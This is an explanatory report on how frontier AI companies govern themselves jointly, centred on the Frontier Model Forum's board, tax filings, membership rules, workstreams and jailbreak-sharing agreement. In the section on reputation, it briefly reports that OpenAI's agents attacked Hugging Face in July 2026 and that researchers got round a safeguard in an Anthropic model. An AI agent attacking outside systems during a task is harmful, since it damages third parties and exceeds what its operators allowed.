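# How frontier AI companies govern themselves jointly: charters, boards and pooled funding

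## What does it mean for AI companies to govern themselves together?

Self-regulation means that the firms in an industry write, apply or enforce their own rules. In AI, these are the few companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. They compete for customers and researchers, but since 2023 they have also worked together on safety. Axios' *New group to represent AI "frontier model" pioneers* (2023) reported on 26 July 2023 that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were founding a non-profit industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a separate standards body, without Microsoft, by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

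Somebody has to decide which models count as frontier models. For purposes of membership, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* counts a general-purpose model as one if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on conventional benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A model can therefore qualify even if better models have been in wide use for most of a year. The Forum chose this loose wording so that more companies could take part.

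### Policies, pledges, bodies and regulators

People use "self-regulation" to mean at least four arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens to a company that breaks its commitments.

When a company departs from its own safety policy, no other company has a say. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would delay a new model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. No rival had to agree to the delay, and Anthropic can shorten it without anyone's permission.

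A joint pledge is a text that several companies sign. It has no staff or budget, and usually nobody is responsible for checking on the signatories. In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six US companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the commitment as voluntary. Two months later, six governments and ten AI companies backed a "Paris call", in which the companies agreed to permit some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce this. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented in December 2026, require even less. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*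 (2026) described them as industry-backed guidelines that are not meant to shape future regulation.

A joint body, unlike a pledge, has employees and a bank account. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), for example, has an executive director, and its member companies fund it and send representatives to its board. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues, which serve a line of business. Such a body can convene people, publish guidance and pass on warnings, but punishing a member is harder. The FMF's *Membership* lists criteria for admission, such as publishing one's own guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models. It lists no penalty for a member that later falls short.

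A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that makes rules for its members and can penalise those that break them, often under a government regulator. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the US Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. It can fine a firm or bar a broker from the business. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a body on this model for AI, TechCentral reported.

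A company can consistently accept some of these arrangements and refuse others, so it is not much use to ask whether it "supports self-regulation" without specifying which kind. Meta belongs to the FMF and signed the White House Accord. But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta holds that each company should answer for the safety of its own products.

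### The working parts

A joint body starts from a charter, which here includes the bylaws. The charter fixes the body's purpose, who may join, how members vote and how they choose the board. If a new safety practice needs every member's vote, it can be only as strict as the least willing member will accept, but if a majority is enough, members who object have to comply or leave.

The board typically hires the director, approves the budget and decides what the body publishes in its name. Working groups do most of the drafting. Each one brings together specialists in one subject from the member companies, such as the people who test whether models would help someone make a biological weapon. Member dues pay for the staff and meetings, so a company that dislikes the direction of the work can threaten to stop paying. The Frontier Model Forum weakens that threat somewhat by asking each member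 to commit to at least three years of financial support.

Such bodies also use their texts in different ways, and reports often don't distinguish between them. Suppose the members want to keep frontier models from helping criminals break into computer networks.

- Writing a standard means agreeing on a rule, for example that every developer must measure a model's skill at cyberattacks before release and hold the model back above a stated score.
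- Testing means putting the model through the attacks and recording the score.
- Auditing means examining whether the company ran the tests as the rule requires and acted on the result.
- Certifying means that someone with recognised authority vouches that a company, a model or an auditor meets the standard.
- Enforcing means imposing a cost on a company that does not: a fine, expulsion, a ban on release.

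One organisation doesn't have to do all of this. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, the plan for SAFA includes rules for reporting safety incidents, support for outside testers and a system for qualifying auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, which a centre in the US Department of Commerce already partly does.

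### Why rivals would cooperate

Outsiders cannot easily tell competing companies apart. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King's 2008 study of the US chemical industry, builds on the idea of a "reputation commons", which exists whenever one firm's conduct changes how observers judge another. The term compares an industry's reputation to a shared fishery or pasture that any user can spoil. Firms share a reputation partly because people who cannot see which plants are careful will distrust them all. Administrative convenience is another reason. When the US government could not work out which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, it charged every chemical producer a fee towards the clean-up. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) said of US nuclear operators, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The operators had founded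 INPO to inspect one another after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

Barnett and King tried to measure this using 92 industrial accidents from 1980 to 2000, each of which had injured or killed someone. For each accident, they calculated how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations strayed from their expected course over the next five days. Before the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, an average accident at one firm took about 0.3 per cent off the share price of other firms in the same line of business. In that disaster, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in India and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The average loss was about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and late 1989, when the industry's US trade association began rolling out Responsible Care, a joint programme of safety and public outreach. After that, the loss was negligible.

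The figures fit the theory that a disaster makes firms' fortunes more dependent on one another and a joint programme reduces that dependence, but they do not prove it. Barnett and King checked whether the memory of Bhopal had faded and found no significant effect of elapsed time, but with one disaster and one programme in the data, it is hard to rule out every other explanation. The figures also do not show that plants became safer. Earlier studies that Barnett and King cite found that members of Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than non-members. Their own evidence suggests that disclosure was the likely mechanism. Companies gave plant tours, told neighbours about the risks and communicated quickly after an accident. A joint AI body could likewise reassure investors without making any model safer.

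Events in 2026 suggest that AI companies suffer, at least to a degree, for one another's failures. In June the US commerce secretary placed two new Anthropic models under export controls after researchers at Amazon got round a safeguard in one of them, and Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide for two weeks. About a month later, TechCentral reported, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed Hassabis's proposal, which promised a more predictable procedure. The response to another incident suggests that rivals are less exposed. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, and California later sued OpenAI, partly over the attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. When officials can identify the company responsible, its rivals have less to fear and less reason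 to pay for a joint scheme.

Cooperation can also save money. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which members exchange information about flaws such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), people who try to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities. A company that has found a new jailbreak loses little by warning the others, and may spare them the same search. The June affair illustrates this fairly well, because Anthropic showed that less capable models from its rivals could do what the government had objected to in Anthropic's own.

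A credible private scheme may lead legislators to decide that they need not act, or it may give them text to adopt later. Hassabis hoped for adoption. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Critics suspect that such schemes are often meant to forestall legislation. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* concedes that some look like public relations, meant to reduce criticism or the threat of regulation. Andrew King, who wrote the chemical study with Barnett, still thinks the world needs them. "Firms can regulate where nations cannot," he argues in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, since they span the globe and often have more money than states. That matters for AI, which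 crosses borders easily, but it helps only if foreign firms join, and Hassabis did not spell out how a US body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

### The free-rider problem

A better reputation for the industry helps every firm in it, including those that did nothing to earn it. Barnett and King found that Responsible Care protected its members in the chemical industry from the effects of other firms' accidents no better than it protected non-members. A company may therefore prefer to let its rivals pay to improve the industry's reputation.

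A small example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Three firms must each decide whether to spend $6 million on thorough testing of their models. Each firm that tests lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, which is worth $4 million to each of the three. One firm's testing therefore gives the group a net gain of $6 million, but the firm itself loses $2 million. If *n* of the other firms test, a firm ends up with 4(*n* + 1) − 6 million dollars if it tests and 4*n* million if it does not.

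| Other firms that test | Result for a firm that tests | Result for a firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |

In every row, the firm is better off by 2 if it skips the test. If all three firms reason this way, they all skip it and finish with 0, although each would have had 6 if all had paid. For similar reasons, the economist Mancur Olson and the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in the 1960s that we should not expect voluntary arrangements of this sort to arise at all.

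Competition adds to the temptation. The Business Times reported that Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every company waited six weeks, none would fall behind the others, but a company that didn't wait would move ahead.

Anthropic delayed anyway, so the table must leave something out. One omission is the harm that an accident does only to the firm responsible. In the chemical study, the firm at fault lost about 1.4 per cent of its share price after an average accident and a further 2.6 per cent if an employee died. If testing saved a firm 7 of its own money instead of 4, it would pay the 6 for testing whatever the others did.

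Where self-interest isn't enough to make firms test, a penalty can make up the difference. A fine of 3 for skipping the test makes testing the better choice in every row. An SRO can impose such a fine, but a pledge has no way to enforce one. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, as saying that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He overstates it a little, because a benefit reserved for firms that test would work as well as a fine if it were worth more than 2. Customers or insurers might provide one by preferring firms with a certificate. Barnett and King explain that for membership to earn firms such a benefit, careless firms must find it too expensive to join and careful ones must gain by joining. Somebody credible, usually a third-party auditor, must check compliance, and outsiders must be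 able to reward or punish firms individually. Responsible Care had no outside certification in its early years. Fines are not always possible either, since in many industries antitrust law forbids a trade body to control and sanction its members.

People who share a resource can cooperate better than Olson and Hardin expected. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries, forests and aquifers whose users had kept to rules they made themselves. She concluded that they succeeded because they could negotiate, observe one another and enforce what they had agreed. AI companies can negotiate, but observing one another is harder because outsiders do not see a training run. Asianet Newsable reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on capability, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model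 predicts the next piece of text. A shared measure would make it easier to see who had exceeded the limits, provided that developers published honest figures or let someone check them, but the companies would still need a way to enforce those limits.

### Timeline

- **26 July 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the FMF.
- **October 2023:** The FMF's founders and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund (AISF), a research fund of over $10 million.
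- **May 2024:** Amazon and Meta join the FMF.
- **28 March 2025:** The FMF announces its members' information-sharing agreement.
- **July 2026:** Hassabis publishes his proposal for a standards body.
- **15 September 2026:** OpenAI confirms that it is working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
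- **24 September 2026:** The Information reports the plan for SAFA.
- **29 September 2026:** Six US companies sign the White House Accord.
- **November 2026:** Six governments and ten AI companies back the Paris call.
- **3 December 2026:** The Accord's signatories and US officials agree on dates for its first steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.
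- **4 December 2026:** King Charles III presents the Dumfries House Principles.

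## Who controls the joint bodies?

The companies that fund the Frontier Model Forum also choose its board, and in more than three years they have given no seat on it to an academic, an official or a campaign group. Their first plans left somewhat more room for outsiders. In the joint announcement of July 2023, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, the four founders promised a charter, a working group, an executive board and an advisory board. They also planned to consult governments and civil society within weeks on "the design of the Forum". In the version on the Forum's own website, the consultation is about the Forum's "work". The difference matters a little, because outsiders could most easily have asked for a seat while the founders were still designing the body.

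| Promised in July 2023 | What the Forum has made public since |
|---|---|
| A charter | Short descriptions of its governance, but no charter or bylaws |
| An executive board | An "operating board" of member companies' representatives |
| A working group | Workstreams on biology, cyberattacks, security, nuclear risk and safety frameworks |
| Funding | Fees from member companies |
| An advisory board | No members, meetings or advice |
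| Consultation on the design | No account of what anyone said |

### The board

The fullest public account of the Forum's governance is in its tax return. Most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year and answer questions about who runs them. Siviq, a website that republishes these returns, has the Forum's return for its first year, July 2023 to June 2024.

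The Forum reported that it had one class of voting members and that each voting member could appoint one director. Microsoft therefore has the same formal say as Anthropic, a far younger company. The Forum also reported that no governance decision needed the approval of its members or of anyone else outside the board, so the companies exercise their power through the directors they appoint.

The return lists directors without their employers, but other documents name most of the employers. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the board members as of December 2025, with their job titles.

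| Company | Director in the year to June 2024 | Director in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jack Clark until October 2023; Michael Sellitto | Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs |
| Google | Nicklas Lundblad | Owen Larter, head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer |
| OpenAI | Anna Makanju | Sasha Baker, head of national security policy |
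| Amazon | None listed | Nicole Foster, a director at Amazon Web Services |
| Meta | None listed | Polina Zvyagina, director of AI policy and governance |

Lundblad's place in the table is inferred by elimination, since each of the four founders had one seat. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, about six weeks before the reporting year ended, and had apparently not filled their seats.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each changed their director since 2023, which suggests that a seat belongs to the company rather than the individual. A director who annoyed their employer by voting for a strict rule could presumably lose the seat. Four of the six directors in 2025 had jobs in policy or public affairs, and none had a title that suggests authority over training or releasing models. They can decide what the Forum publishes, but other people at their companies largely decide whether to act on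 it.

The Forum reported that each company's director gave it an average of one hour a week, unpaid, while its executive director, Chris Meserole, worked 40. An hour a week is enough to approve a budget and read drafts, but hardly enough to write them. Much of the practical influence must therefore lie with the staff and with the specialists the companies send to the working groups. Meserole came from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. He is the only person in the Forum's leadership who does not work for an AI company, but he reports to a board that six AI companies appoint.

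### How many votes make a decision?

The return reports five voting directors, but the four founding companies could have appointed only four. The fifth was almost certainly Meserole, whom the Forum listed as both an officer and a director. The Forum's explanation of how members appoint directors ends mid-sentence, at a comma, so a clause about his seat may be missing. The December 2025 annual report lists six board members but not Meserole, and it is unclear whether he still has a vote.

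Meserole's vote would matter when the companies disagree. If only the six companies vote and a simple majority decides, a proposal needs four votes, and any three companies can block it. If Meserole votes too, a majority of the seven votes is still four, and he can break a tie between the companies. If the rules require unanimity, his vote cannot pass a proposal that any company opposes. The Forum has not published its voting rule, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies.

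The plan for a separate standards body, SAFA, gives the Forum's voting rule some practical interest. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hold three of the Forum's six company seats. Under a simple majority rule, they would be one vote short unless Meserole had a vote and sided with them. Under a unanimity rule, Meta, whose chief executive rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, could block them alone. No public evidence shows that the three companies considered this, and they may have wanted a separate body for other reasons, but in a body without Meta, Microsoft and Amazon they would not need those companies' votes.

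### "Independent" directors

Four of the Forum's five voting directors were employees of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum told the IRS that these four were independent, but they were not independent in the ordinary sense.

The IRS asks a narrower question. Under its instructions for Form 990, a director counts as independent if, throughout the year,

- neither the organisation nor a related one paid the director as an officer or employee;
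- neither paid the director more than $10,000 as a contractor, apart from reasonable fees for sitting on the board; and
- neither the director nor a family member had a dealing with the organisation, or in some cases a related one, that it must report as a transaction with an insider, such as a loan.

Crampton's salary comes from Microsoft, so it would count against her independence only if Microsoft were a "related" organisation. The IRS uses that word mainly for organisations where one controls the other or both are under the same control, such as a parent company and its subsidiary. The Forum had four equal members, so no single company controlled it, and it accordingly reported no related organisations. Under the IRS instructions, a director also does not lose independence merely by receiving the ordinary financial benefits of membership in a business league, or 501(c)(6).

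The test makes sense for finding directors who might enrich themselves at a non-profit's expense, but it was not designed to find directors whose employers have a stake in what the non-profit recommends. Meserole, the Forum's only voting director who did not work for an AI company, was also the only one to fail the test, because the Forum paid him a salary.

The same difficulty affects the Forum's conflict-of-interest policy. Every director must sign a statement each year agreeing to comply, and certain people must disclose financial interests and family ties that could cause a conflict. This would help if a director wanted the Forum to hire a relative's consultancy, but it does much less about conflicts that arise because directors come from member companies. A director whose company is about to release a model may have to vote on guidance that would delay the release or make it more expensive.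 The Forum could ask that director to abstain, but all six companies have a stake in most questions of safety practice, and if all six abstained, nobody would be left to decide.

The Forum also had what it called "independent persons" set Meserole's pay, using data on comparable salaries. They were presumably the company directors, who count as independent for that purpose too. This is a sound way to prevent an executive from setting his own pay, but it also means that the member companies set the pay of the person who might have to tell them that their practices are inadequate.

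### Missing policies and unaudited accounts

In its first year, the Forum had no whistleblower or document retention policy. An accounting firm prepared its tax return, but no independent accountant had audited or reviewed its financial statements.

These gaps are easy to overstate. The Forum hired Meserole in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024, and many two-person organisations have no whistleblower policy. Such a policy would ordinarily protect people who report misconduct inside the Forum, but not an engineer at a member company who believes the company is about to release a dangerous model, which is what people usually mean by whistleblowing in AI.

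Whether the Forum filled the gaps as it grew matters more, but there is little public evidence on this. The December 2025 annual report gives revenue and the shares of spending in round figures, with no auditor's statement and nothing on internal policies. Siviq's index of the Forum's filings contains only the first return. The return for the year to June 2025 was due in November 2025, or in May 2026 with the usual extension, so a second one should exist by now. Tax-exempt organisations must give a copy of a recent return to anyone who asks.

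### Is the charter public?

Organisations must also state on Form 990 whether and how they make their governing documents available to the public. In a return that Meserole signed in February 2025, the Forum said it had spent its first year developing these documents and policies. It said it had recently added information about eligibility, governance and its mandate to its website and planned "to do more", but it did not claim to have published the documents themselves.

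The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have published a charter or bylaws. Its *Publications* list, which runs from the launch to the end of July 2026, contains issue briefs, technical reports, comments to government agencies and news items, but neither of those documents. The menu of its website in 2026 has no entry for them either.

US tax law does not generally require a business league to publish its bylaws, and many do not. Some of their contents may be available in other documents. Anyone can order the Forum's certificate of incorporation from Delaware, where it is incorporated, but such certificates are often brief and leave the details to the bylaws. A business league can claim its tax status without applying to the IRS, but if the Forum did apply, it must show the application and supporting papers to anyone who asks.

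Because the Forum's bylaws are unpublished, outsiders cannot find out how many votes it takes to approve a safety practice, whether the board can expel a member, what happens to a company that stops paying, or whether the companies could create a seat for someone from outside the industry without changing their rules. Publishing the bylaws would do the Forum little harm, since voting rules seem unlikely to reveal commercial secrets.

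### The advisory board

Of the promises made in 2023, only the advisory board would have given outsiders a standing role. In July, the Frontier Model Forum's founders said that the board would come "over the coming months" and would help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. They repeated the promise almost word for word in October, in the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

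By 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had weakened the wording, describing a "global advisory board" with leaders from academia and civil society, which would inform its work. The Forum now mentions only the executive director and the board of company representatives when it describes its governance.

It seems very likely that the advisory board was never set up. The Forum would probably have announced the appointment of a dozen eminent advisers, since its list of news items includes much smaller events, such as joining a US government consortium and awarding research grants. Neither that list nor the annual report mentions them. The Forum has apparently never explained what happened. The founders may have failed to agree on names, decided that a board wasn't worth the effort, or neglected the plan.

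Outsiders have other ways to be heard. The Forum invites external specialists to its working group on biological risks, which met every two months in the period the annual report covers. The AI Safety Fund was to have an advisory committee that included independent experts, but that committee was to deal with research grants, not the Forum's own strategy. Late in 2026 the Forum also asked for public comments, until 21 December, on a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. The Forum says in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* that it will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and use those it finds relevant.

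In each case, outsiders comment on a subject the Forum has already chosen. An advisory board could have questioned that choice, for example by asking why the Forum had published nothing on a risk its members found awkward. The board would have had no vote, and the companies could have ignored it, but ignoring named advisers who can complain in public is more embarrassing than ignoring an email.

### Who may join

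The founders first restricted membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models, which they defined as models exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, a new model would stop meeting that definition as soon as it became one of the existing models. The current definition avoids this problem by using a 12-month comparison. The Forum also relaxed the "develop and deploy" requirement, so a company now needs the expertise and resources to develop *or* deploy frontier models at scale.

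The conditions on safety became more specific over the same period. In 2023 an applicant had to show a "strong commitment" to safety. The Frontier Model Forum now expects each member to

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society;
- show that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and that these assessments can delay or suspend a release;
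- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society; and
- take part in the Forum's workshops and activities.

The second condition is the most demanding because it rules out a company whose safety reviewers cannot delay a model. But it requires only that a review *may* lead to a delay, so a company that has never delayed a model could meet it with a written procedure. The published criteria also do not identify who judges the evidence or include an appeal for companies the Forum turns away. If the board decides, as seems likely, companies are judging whether to admit their competitors.

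The Forum still has six members, all American. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok models, was not among them. The Forum does not publish applications, so outsiders cannot tell whether xAI applied and failed or never wanted to join. No Chinese developer is a member either, although the criteria do not exclude companies by nationality.

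Meta's membership in the Forum is slightly uncertain. When the Forum released its method for rating jailbreaks, it printed supportive statements from executives at the other five companies but none from Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta left, since it may have had nothing to add. Nobody appears to have announced a departure, and Meserole's testimony is the latest clear confirmation that Meta is a member.

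### Whose purpose does the Forum serve?

As a 501(c)(6) organization under US law, the Frontier Model Forum has to promote the common business interest of its members. It may not exist to make a profit, and its earnings may not go to private individuals. A charity, or 501(c)(3), has to serve the public. The Forum says it "provides public benefits related to AI safety and security", which is consistent with its business purpose because fewer disasters are also better for the industry. The two aims conflict when a precaution would protect the public but cost the members more than it saved them. The Forum's legal form allows its directors to recommend such a precaution but gives them no particular reason to.

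The board has also been free to change the Forum's purpose. In 2023 one of its four objectives was to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. By 2024 it had dropped that objective but still listed "independent research" among its aims. It now commits more simply to advancing the science of safety and security, and concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The companies could make these changes without anyone else's permission, though there is a good case for a small organisation doing fewer things.

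The law allows business leagues to lobby, and many exist largely to do so, but the Forum has a policy against it. Its first tax return is consistent with that policy, reporting at most $2,000 of lobbying expenditure. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures.

The boundary is sometimes hard to find. In the same testimony he advised policymakers to strengthen the existing channels for sharing information about AI threats, one of which is the Forum's own, instead of creating entirely new ones. The Forum would benefit if legislators took this advice, though it may well be right, since new institutions take time to earn trust. The policy also leaves the member companies free to lobby for themselves.

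### Other ways to build a board

AI companies have accepted outsiders on a board before. In 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Google's laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a charity-like forum on the effects of AI, and planned a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members. Google and the other founders of the Frontier Model Forum said in 2023 that they wanted to build on the Partnership's work, but they did not copy its board structure.

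The Partnership's history also shows the limits of reserving seats for outsiders. One of the independent directors it announced in January 2017 was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. He now runs one of the largest AI companies. In 2020 the digital-rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership, complaining that it had not seen the member companies change their attitudes. Outsiders with seats can see the papers, object before a decision and resign in public, but they cannot make a company do anything that the body has no power to require.

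A joint body can also take its rules from an older organisation. The Coalition for Secure AI, which Google and other companies launched in July 2024 to develop security practices, is a project of the standards organisation OASIS. The Agentic AI Foundation, which dates from December 2025 and looks after shared software for AI agents, is a fund within the Linux Foundation. Companies still fund these bodies and help to run them, but under rules that the host also applies to its other projects. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum set up a separate corporation, so they could write its rules themselves, and they have not had to disclose them.

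## What do the Frontier Model Forum's working groups produce?

The Frontier Model Forum does not publish its bylaws, but it does publish safety guidance. By the end of July 2026, it had published 18 issue briefs (short papers on a single topic), five longer technical reports and a research update on nuclear security. Specialists from the member companies contribute through five working groups, which the Forum calls workstreams. The Forum also runs a confidential channel through which members warn one another about threats, and in November 2026 it released a scale for rating jailbreaks. This work could restrain a company only if a document required members to do something, or at least let outsiders see which members do it.

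### The five workstreams

| Workstream | Subjects it has covered, judging by the titles |
|---|---|
| Biology | Types of safety test and safeguard, tiers for reporting test results, thresholds for dangerous capability |
| Cyber | Managing the risk of advanced cyberattacks, rating jailbreaks |
| Security | Basic protections for AI developers, security practices for AI agents |
| Nuclear | AI and nuclear security |
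| Frontier frameworks | What a company's safety framework should contain, how to set thresholds, how to use outside assessors |

Five of the 18 briefs are about biology, more than on any other subject. Most of the Forum's papers define terms or sort practices into types, and eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. This is reasonable in a young field, and some of the advice is practical enough for engineers to use without being required to. In June 2026, for example, the Forum divided the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) into four layers: the model, the software around it, the environment where it runs and the outside tools it can use. Meserole explained to Congress that the model and its software fail in ways that are hard to predict, but fixed controls on the environment and tools can contain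 the damage.

### How a report reaches publication

The Frontier Model Forum published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* on 13 February 2026. A frontier AI framework is a company's published plan for handling severe risks. The company identifies the risks, sets thresholds of dangerous capability, and explains how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add if a model reaches one. The report is part of a series on putting such plans into practice, *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

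The Forum attributes the report's findings to discussions among experts at the member companies, but does not make clear whether those experts or its own staff wrote the draft. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, the group also works with outside specialists, and experts review everything before publication. The Forum says this review is needed because papers on cyberattacks can give away dangerous information, which is a separate concern from whether the members' thresholds are strict enough. The Forum does not identify the reviewers, and its list of publications shows no earlier draft of the report or call for comments on it. Outsiders therefore seem to have taken part only by invitation, if at all.

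The most useful part of the report compares the members' own cyber thresholds as of February 2026. Several refer to "zero-day" flaws, meaning ones the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Company | What a model must be able to do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
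| Google | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Automatically break into a well-protected corporate network, or find and exploit critical zero-day flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, or cause widespread economic damage through fraud |
| Microsoft ("high" tier) | Give a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
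| OpenAI ("high" tier) | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |

The Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus emerging around two dangers: models that help unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out a whole attack without human help. Companies' thresholds still differ. A model that needed a moderately skilled person to guide it towards new flaws could cross Amazon's threshold but not Meta's, which requires automated discovery. The thresholds also rely on adjectives such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material". The Forum acknowledges that developers must still judge for themselves how much help counts, and that this makes companies harder to compare. It suggests that developers should agree on what "significant" means, but does not propose a definition.

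The Forum is more forthcoming about technical trade-offs. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. The likelihood and scale of harm matter more but are hard to estimate, so most members use capability thresholds as a compromise. The Forum suggests using computing power to select models for closer review, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed materially.

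Members do not have to follow any of this. The Forum mostly writes that companies "should" or "could" do something, such as keep their accounts of likely attackers up to date, and sets no penalty for ignoring it. The comparison covers only what the companies had written, not whether any model had crossed a threshold or what its developer did next.

### The information-sharing agreement

All the members signed the information-sharing agreement of March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections. Before the agreement, the Forum had made more modest efforts, such as helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published research on several jailbreaks.

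The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks and poisoned data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can exchange details of suspected attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

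Only member companies may receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine purposes for which they may use it, all connected with safety and security. A company can use a rival's warning to test its own model, train away a known weakness or improve its monitoring. Presumably, it may not use the warning to build a better product. That limit is hard to enforce for capabilities of concern, because a company that learns what a rival's model can do also learns that the capability is possible.

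The Forum calls the sharing voluntary. It does not appear to have published the agreement, and its public descriptions mention no duty to share, so a company that finds a dangerous flaw can apparently withhold it.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, noted that it was unclear how members implemented and used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, only partly clarified this. The Forum reported that members had exchanged the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

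The Forum gave no figures, however, and described no flaw that a member had fixed because of a warning. Three months later, it claimed that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without an example. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a working jailbreak would help criminals. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings, the number of companies that sent one and the typical time before others acted while revealing very little to attackers.

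The channel is also narrower than the founders intended. In 2023 they tasked the Forum with setting up ways for companies, governments and others to share information. In May 2026 the Forum still described the exchange as a pilot among its six members, though it planned to bring in other frontier developers and was exploring ways to share with governments. Until other developers are brought in, those outside the Forum, such as xAI, get no warnings through this channel.

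### Sharing, reporting and responding

Governments have their own reasons to want to know when something goes wrong. In the May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum tried to distinguish three activities that people often confuse. An invented case shows how they differ.

Information sharing goes on continuously and in all directions. For example, a company that finds a jailbreak in its model might warn its rivals before anyone has misused it. Incident reporting runs in one direction and starts with a specific event. If criminals then use the jailbreak to break into a hospital's network, the company formally notifies a public authority, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is what the company's engineers do in the meantime to close the criminals' accounts, repair the safeguard and investigate, perhaps with outside help.

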